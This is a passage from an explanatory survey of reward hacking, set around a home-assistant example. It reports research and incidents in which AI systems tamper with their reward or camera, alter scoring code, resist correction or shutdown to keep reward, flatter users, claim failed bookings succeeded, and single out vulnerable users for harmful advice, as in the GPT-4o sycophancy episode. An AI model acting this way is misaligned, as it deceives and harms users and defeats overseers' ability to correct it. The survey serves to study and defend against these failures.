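Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy values each at 1. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so the proxy never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

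But the harmless cases disappear once the robot can choose between actions at random. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a policy that always cleans the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.8. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

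Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all policies, including those that randomise between actions, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies in order of their true value. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. On a map of all possible visit frequencies, policies with equal proxy scores therefore lie along straight lines, and so do policies with equal true value. If the two sets of lines aren't parallel, some small step from almost any point raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. If they are parallel, the proxy and the true value rank policies either identically or in exactly opposite order. Considering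 only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, because that region also contains small steps in every direction.

A finite list of distinct policies, by contrast, always has some useful unhackable proxy that ignores at least one difference between policies. A company could exploit this by letting the assistant choose only among a few tested routines. The company would still have to find such a proxy, and the proof that one exists starts from the true reward function, which the company doesn't know.

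The impossibility result depends on a definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues say may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy can count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, though the robot is unlikely to learn a policy that does so. The definition also ignores how large the loss is and how likely training is to find it, so a proxy that could make the woman lose a minute of sleep fails the test along with one that could make her lose all her friends. Later work requires only that the proxy correlate with true value under the base policy. When Alexander Pan and colleagues built deliberately faulty rewards for nine settings in 2022, agents gamed five of them.

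The theorem does show that rewarding an agent for a narrow task can't guarantee that higher scores never conflict with people's broader values. That guarantee would require a score that ranked everything the agent could do in the same order as those values.

### When the score leaves something out

Soares's argument about omitted variables didn't rule out an agent leaving the omitted things alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where limited resources make that impossible. People value several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The paper proves necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete proxy indefinitely makes total value arbitrarily low. According to Skalse and colleagues, the result applies where each attribute has diminishing returns and each further gain requires giving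 up more of something else.

Suppose the woman is awake for 16 hours. She spends x hours on entertainment, which counts toward the score, and the remaining y hours with other people, which doesn't. The value of the day is ln x + ln y.

| Entertainment (hours) | Other people (hours) | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.16 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.71 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 15.99 | 0.01 | −1.83 |

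The assistant improves her day at first because she had too little entertainment. Past eight hours, each extra minute of entertainment is worth less than the minute with other people that it replaces. Over the last hour, ln x barely rises while ln y falls without limit.

The "arbitrarily low" result depends on that last feature. If a day without company were worth 1 instead of minus infinity, the loss would be limited. The theorem also concerns endless optimisation, whereas a real assistant can rearrange only part of anyone's day. Finally, the theorem assumes that the attributes compete, but an assistant could improve the lighting without reducing the woman's time with friends, even if the score ignored friends.

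Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if the reward function can refer to the full state of the world, or if they can update the proxy as they go. In the example, someone who reviewed the assistant's work when entertainment reached nine hours would have lost very little, and could then add time with other people to the score. They would have to notice that the score left it out before that time was all gone.

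### How often large errors occur

Another line of research treats the difference between proxy and true value as a random error, leaving aside what the proxy omits. The effect of optimising the proxy then depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has *light tails* if the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially, as with human height, where nobody is ten times the average. It has *heavy tails* if the probability falls more slowly, as with wealth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

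Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can protect against such errors if the errors have light tails. In that case, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty is loosened. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base policy, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

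The difference follows from how KL divergence is calculated. Suppose the error in the score is independent of true value, and the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x². A policy can raise its average score by at least one point by leaving almost all its outputs unchanged and, one time in 1,000, choosing an output with an error of at least 1,000 points. The base policy produces such an output one time in a million, so the change adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Choosing errors of at least a million points, one time in a million, adds about 0.00001 nats. A KL penalty therefore hardly discourages this way of raising the score, which leaves true value unchanged.

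Now suppose the probability of an error larger than x is e^(−x). An error of 1,000 points is so rare under the base policy that producing one such error per 1,000 outputs requires a KL divergence of about 0.99 nats, and relying on even larger errors increases the divergence. The policy does better by favouring moderately higher scores across all outputs, which also tends to select for true value.

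Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to look for extreme scores in existing reward models, and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They expect that future sources of reward may behave differently, because heavy tails are common in the real world. A count of video views could easily have heavy tails, for example, though a rating from 0 to 10 can't. For heavy tails, they also show only that the useless high-scoring policies exist, not that training would find outputs that the base policy produces once in a trillion times. A catastrophic Goodhart policy is also no worse than the policy the developers started with.

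Light-tailed errors don't by themselves guarantee that hard optimisation is safe either. In Gans's example, every score lies between 0 and 1, so the errors' tails are as light as they can be, yet hard optimisation nearly halves true value because the proxy overrates the worst suggestion and underrates the best one. Any result showing that light tails make optimisation safe must therefore also assume something about how the errors relate to true value. Flattery probably violates such an assumption, because it may raise a score most when the honest answer is unwelcome.

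### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the whole curve for language models in 2022. Doing this with people would have taken a very large number of paid comparisons, so in place of human raters they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, as the gold standard. They used this gold model to judge pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its judgements. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

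They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of KL, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both, α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, and returns to the starting level at d = 5. KL for best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when n is about 1,400 answers.

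Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

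Noise like that in the basketball example can't explain these curves by itself, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise didn't meet the formula's assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart failure were involved.

The gold model is also the experiment's main weakness, because it was trained on people's comparisons and so was a proxy too. The curves measure when optimising a small model's score stops raising the score from a larger model with the same architecture. If both models gave high scores to confident but false answers, the gold score would rise while people became worse informed, and the measured turning point would come later than the true one.

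Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policies still got worse after a point, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person, so the standard was again a model's judgement.

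Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simple model,

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At most, a policy can use the data to pick the best of those, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ × √(2 ln N) above average.

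To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a third. Developers can also use it as a rough rule for stopping, by letting the permitted KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, optimisation moves the policy further from the base without any more information about which changes are improvements.

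The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models are meant to generalise to new answers, so the close fit is a little surprising. It may mean that these models generalise less than people hope, or that the same curve can arise for other reasons. As in the earlier experiments, the fitted curve describes agreement with another model.

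### How much information a safe proxy needs

If comparisons limit how much an agent can gain, they might also limit how capable an agent can safely be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who fixes a score for outcomes in advance. An agent then learns how the world works and maximises that score.

They count performance as catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold set between two extremes. At one extreme, a robot with no information about the world or its designer's wishes falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. At the other, a superintelligent robot does everything in its power to maximise an arbitrary score, and the result may look nothing like the world people know.

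In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the company wants the assistant to bring about a safe one at least half the time. The possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and circumstances unknown to the company determine which group the assistant can reach. The assistant will bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The company therefore needs a score that ranks a safe outcome highest in about half of the million groups.

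Raising the chance of safety in one group from 1/1,000 to 1/2 takes about 4 bits of information about what people value, so the whole score needs about 4 million bits. The general theorem has the same form:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the probability, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how much better than arbitrary optimisation the result has to be, which is 4 bits in the example.

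Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 4 million bits would take at least 4 million comparisons, far more than the 90,000 in the 2022 experiment. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a reward model built on a language model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text about what people value. That information counts towards the 4 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that safe outcomes are much harder to specify. They consider an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one record might take terabytes, and the score might have to cover millions or billions of them, because the agent probably couldn't bring about any particular one. If the score counts power cuts, for instance, the agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger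 protective shutdowns. Forbidding this would prevent only one way of gaming the score, as with the patches Soares describes.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is safe gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. This argument is the weakest step in applying the result to real systems. If one group contained every future in which the assistant leaves the woman's life much as it is, some member of that group would nearly always be attainable, and a would be close to 1. The size of the bound depends on how well a learner can generalise from the cases people have judged, which is a form of the question Hibbard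 and Yudkowsky disputed.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents a looser version of the same concern, called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Training compresses many human criteria into one number, so outputs as different as a valid proof and an invented one can receive the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis organises known examples well, but it doesn't predict how much a proxy can be compressed before optimising it stops helping.

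The bound applies to a score that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the score as the agent works would reduce the information needed at the start, but leave open how much this would help. They also leave open whether the theorem covers a system that developers train for a limited time and then deploy unchanged, since it may not be maximising any score.

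Goldilocks' Law is a more encouraging theorem about agents with limited capability. The agent balances the score against KL divergence from a harmless starting policy, much as in the three-output example. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength lets the agent do better than the starting policy. The theorem requires only that the harmless policies sometimes differ in value, so that choosing among them can bring a gain.

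The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the strength. For the three afternoon suggestions, b = 29 is about right and b = 121 is already no better than leaving the assistant alone. But calculating those figures required the true values, which the company doesn't have.

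## When the agent acts on the signal or on the people who give it

So far, the home assistant has only chosen what happens in the woman's day, and the instruments have recorded the result accurately. A more capable assistant could also raise the score by editing the sleep record or the scoring program. It could change what it perceives, for instance by putting a photograph of her smiling in front of its camera. It could also change the woman, so that she smiles more and gives higher ratings whatever her days are like. All of these are *tampering*. Designers have theoretical defences for the program and the camera, but these protect the woman much less.

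### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. The box changes nothing at first, but at every step the agent can give it a program for rewriting what comes through. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

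A reinforcement learner observes its reward along with everything else, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, on every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

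P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.6, this threshold is about 71%, and the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations match some goal, and each step of delay halves what the goal is worth. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can show the right observation in one, the agent uses the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 500 chance that it works. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. Only this agent doesn't keep using the box, because observations it wrote itself reveal nothing about the world outside. But an assistant that only wanted knowledge would be a poor companion for an elderly woman, since it would value her mainly for the surprising observations she provided.

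Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove them. AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that no computer could run, is a special case of their first agent. *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward.

A reinforcement learner that has fooled itself with the delusion box is not necessarily harmless, because it can still reason and receive information about the world. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can change the agent's program. They argued that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. An assistant that showed itself perfect scores would similarly have a reason to stop the company from repairing it.

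### Where wireheading begins

The usual name for this behaviour is *wireheading*. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it so persistently that they neglected to eat.

Wireheading is hard to define for machines. On one definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of advancing its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. Suppose a machine has to raise atmospheric pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. It is wireheading if it builds a tiny pressurised dome around each barometer, but it is arguably doing its job if it builds one dome around the whole Earth. Between these cases, there is no obvious size of dome at which wireheading stops.

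By this definition, placing the photograph in front of the assistant's camera is wireheading. Showing the comedy clips isn't, because the camera still correctly detects the woman's smile. A drug that makes her smile is harder to classify, because the smile detector works perfectly but her face no longer indicates her mood.

### Tracing tampering with causal diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw an agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. When an agent can affect its own reward function, there are two such paths:

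action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward only by changing the world. A causal diagram can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward, but it can't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may affect another.

In their main example, a robot on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot visits the user, the user corrects it. Elsewhere on the grid are two squares that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. What the robot does depends on how it plans:

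| What the robot maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects worth +1 and collects both |
| Reward according to its present function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the squares, and keeps collecting rocks |
| Reward according to its present function, planning as if its later actions will follow that function too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |
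| What the user really wants, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The function the user would have set if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

A robot that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to flip the switches so that rocks are rewarded, because a future full of rocks scores no better under the present function. But if the robot foresees how a correction would change its behavior, it will resist the correction even when its present reward function is wrong. A robot that ignores this effect is easy to correct, though it also won't protect its reward function from accidental changes.

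The robot that treats corrections as evidence works like the one in the cooperative games described earlier. It may ignore a valid correction if its designers misjudged how corrections relate to what the user wants. This robot and the last one in the table have a reason to make the user's feedback more informative. This is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues point out that doing so could include forcefully interrogating the user.

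The last method suits feedback from people who are easy to influence. The company could have the assistant maximise the score the woman would have chosen if the assistant had only answered questions for a month. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading her that comedy is what matters in life. But if that score counts smiles, the assistant still gains by making her smile more readily.

These results also depend on assumptions about the agent's environment. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read that function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

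In a second version of the grid, the robot can tamper with its inputs. It sees only nearby squares, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts visible diamonds then rewards the robot for the pictures, even though the function itself is unchanged.

### Basing utility on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy for this after considering how people avoid delusions. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He was judging the dogs in his mental model of the world, which he wanted to keep accurate. If he watched a film that evening, the images would change only his model of a make-believe world.

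His agent works in two steps. It learns a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then calculates utility from the states that the model considers likely:

utility = Σ P(state | history, model) × value of that state

In one of his examples, the agent tries to predict a variable that stays the same on three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. While the agent observes the variable, it predicts correctly (3 + 0.5)/4 = 87.5% of the time. If it feeds itself false observations, its predictions are right only half the time. The agent can foresee this loss of accuracy, so it doesn't tamper with its observations.

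If the home assistant worked like this, the photograph would no longer raise the score. The assistant would account for having put the photograph there, so its estimate of her mood would stay the same but become less reliable. It would need good estimates to choose well, so it would have a reason to keep the camera clear. It would not have this reason in a perfectly predictable world, because an agent with an accurate model of such a world doesn't need further observations. Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown the effect only for two small examples.

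He also proved that his agent won't rewrite its own utility function if it makes such changes only when they bring a strict gain and nothing else can alter its program. This is less reassuring when the function is wrong, as it was for the robot that kept collecting rocks.

The method requires designers to describe something the agent will later find in its model, such as "John Smith is healthy". If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching, much like the diamond-making agent that lost track of carbon atoms. Hibbard acknowledged in 2014 that errors in the model also become errors in the utility. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replies that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is true of obvious errors, but an assistant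 could predict people's behavior very well and still be wrong about whether they are content.

Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the assistant stores "90% likely that she is content, 10% likely that she isn't" as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses their order. A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability that she is content now rewards the assistant for making her unhappy. An agent might also game the score by finding beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

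Even an accurate model, read perfectly, does not protect the woman from an assistant that changes her so that almost anything pleases her, because the model would then correctly record that she is pleased.

### Whether a capable agent would seize its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the danger comes from ambiguity in the agent's evidence. Suppose the company sends the assistant a large reward whenever the woman has had a good day. The assistant could conclude that the goal is her good day or that the goal is the arrival of the reward. Both hypotheses fit everything it has observed, since every good day it knows about came with a reward. If it ever arranges for a reward to arrive without a good day, the second hypothesis gains support.

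The paper's argument holds under a few assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and understand when an experiment is worth running. It must not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended, and testing the two hypotheses must take few resources. It also needs a wide enough range of actions to take control of its reward, and must be able to beat people who try to stop it.

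An agent that had secured its reward would still benefit from making it more secure. If there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will switch it off, it can spend more resources to lower the chance to 0.01%, then to 0.001%. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would compete with people for energy and leave none for growing food. An article about their paper in The Decoder describes deploying such an agent as probably incompatible with humanity's survival.

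The bias assumption seems the most doubtful. Language models learn from human writing before they receive any reward, and "good" in that writing hardly ever means a high number. A designer could also try to build in a preference for the intended goal. But Cohen and colleagues' argument requires only a modest chance that the agent takes the other hypothesis seriously, because an unsure agent has a reason to test it.

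Alex Turner raised a deeper objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. If the assistant was arranging a visit when the reward came, training makes it more inclined to arrange visits. This can happen without the assistant valuing reward or even having any idea of it. Similarly, a person can learn from books that cocaine would produce intense pleasure without becoming addicted.

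The objection is a good reason not to treat every trained system as a planner that maximises future reward. It is weaker if the agent tampers by accident while exploring, because the reward then reinforces tampering as it would any other rewarded behaviour. It is also weaker if training makes the value function match the reward more closely, because an accurate value function gives a high estimate to rewiring the reward channel, which does produce a great deal of reward. Designers therefore need to train the agent enough that it learns what they want, but not so much that it learns to value the reward itself.

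An agent can also learn to tamper with its reward signal without having reward as its goal. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, formalise the conditions under which controlling the reward is strictly better than doing the task, and apply them to language models that grade their own work. Suppose a model writes a summary and then grades it, and the grade serves as its reward. Improving the summary might raise an honest grade from 6 to 7, but writing "10" would raise the grade to 10 without any improvement. Training would strengthen the habit of writing high grades whether or not the model had learned that the grades determined its reward.

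In 2024, Carson Denison and others trained language models on a series of tasks designed to progress from flattery to opportunities for tampering. The models did tamper with their own reward, but very rarely. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that leading models sometimes altered the code that tested or scored their work on programming tasks. These results are evidence that trained systems will tamper when it is easy, but not that they would fight to protect a reward they had secured.

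### Why people are the easiest thing to alter

When the score measures pleasure or approval, a person is part of the measuring instrument. Byrnes's warning about agents that alter their users depended on the machines being very capable, but a weak agent can do some of this too. To improve the woman's week, the assistant needs a friend with a free afternoon or a knee that heals, but it may be able to improve her rating of the week with just a few sentences, which any chatbot can produce. It could praise her just before she gives the rating, keep telling her how little most people her age can expect, or agree with her that her daughter is in the wrong.

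The company can encrypt the sensor data and restrict access to the reward program, but it can't shield the woman's mood, beliefs and expectations from the assistant, because the assistant is supposed to affect them. A good conversation changes how she feels, and so does flattery. Designers would need to say which changes are legitimate, but every simple standard permits something bad or forbids something good, as the comparison of her present and future selves showed.

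People also differ in how easily an agent can influence them. An agent that can tell them apart gains most by treating them differently.

### Training on thumbs-up from vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, collected the conversations that received especially good or especially bad feedback, trained the model towards the former and away from the latter, and repeated the process.

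In the conversations, users discussed a personal problem with a therapy chatbot, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. The booking system always returned an error the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence or drug use in people who wanted approval for it. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. The advice model left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political model agreed with even extreme views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

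At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users give sensible feedback and left only a small share who could be won over by harmful advice. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even without any direct statement that they were gullible.

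A company would have trouble noticing this. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the company read 50 conversations chosen at random, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With that share of vulnerable users, the therapy model also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The therapy model had enough clues to tell users apart, unlike the models trained with validation-seeking users, which became less critical of everybody. Personalisation, which companies offer as a benefit, supplies such clues.

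The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But with this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and talked more users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

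When they also let the therapy model write out its reasoning in private before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so the model wasn't necessarily scheming. But a company couldn't rely on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The researchers admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The results show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. With longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harm much further.

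Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them, but they can still be misled. In a 2024 study with real raters, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder form of this problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

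The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen:

| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Weighted 90/10 | Weighted 60/40 |
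|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Neither signal changes between the last two columns, but the flattering answer wins in the last one. This can happen even when the ratings have some value. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its launch checks, and it trusted the users' positive response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' approval couldn't have settled whether the testers were right, because the model had been trained partly to win approval.

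The episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. Users' saved memories may also have made the flattery worse in some cases. There is no sign that the model planned to influence anyone, and training could produce the flattery without such a plan by making agreeable answers more common.

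In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret an answer. It won't help if the chatbot changes what satisfies them, since a person who has come to depend on its approval may be satisfied with it for years. A longer horizon also increases the reward the chatbot can get from such changes, as Carroll and colleagues had proved for a simple class of cases.

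Flattery continued after that version. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

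In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases where the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by enthusiastically confirming a story of persecution. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave higher ratings to conversations where the risk was greater, so a reward built from those ratings would have favoured those conversations.

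## Limiting the optimisation and repairing the proxy

The company can't stop its assistant from affecting the ratings it learns from, or write a score that ranks every possible day correctly. But it can keep the assistant close to familiar behaviour, have it allow for errors in the score, or correct the score when a fault shows up. Each remedy gives up some of the improvement that harder optimisation might have brought.

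### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers usually choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and looking for a measure that correlates with success. In the paper's main example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the designers want short commutes. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a sensible proxy. But cars trained to maximise it block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

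Under this definition, a score is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy visits. An agent games the proxy if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation rules out scores that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A mediocre result doesn't count as gaming if it still beats the base policy. The proxy and the true reward can still differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, such as a permanently blocked on-ramp.

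The usual KL penalty already discourages an agent from moving away from its base policy, but Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising *chi-squared (χ²) divergence* instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of new frequency / base frequency over what the new policy does, whereas χ² divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (new frequency / base frequency − 1)

If the new policy makes an event 100 times as common, that event contributes 4.6 to the KL average and 99 to the χ² average. The difference matters most for rare, extreme errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, as the errors become larger and rarer, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero but the χ² divergence stays at about 1.

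Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. To see why this holds, we can rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder contributes at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy gain. The rest of the proxy gain is r times the true gain.

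Gans's three suggestions for an idle afternoon show how the bound behaves. The correlation in that example was 0.88, and b measured how hard the company optimised.

| b | KL | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.78 | at least +0.081 | +0.114 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 2.89 | at least +0.039 | +0.041 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 23.0 | no worse than −0.201 | −0.188 |

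Between the last two rows, the KL divergence grows two and a half times and χ² grows eightfold. The guarantee also turns negative, so the company would know to stop before b = 200 without seeing the true value of the optimised suggestions.

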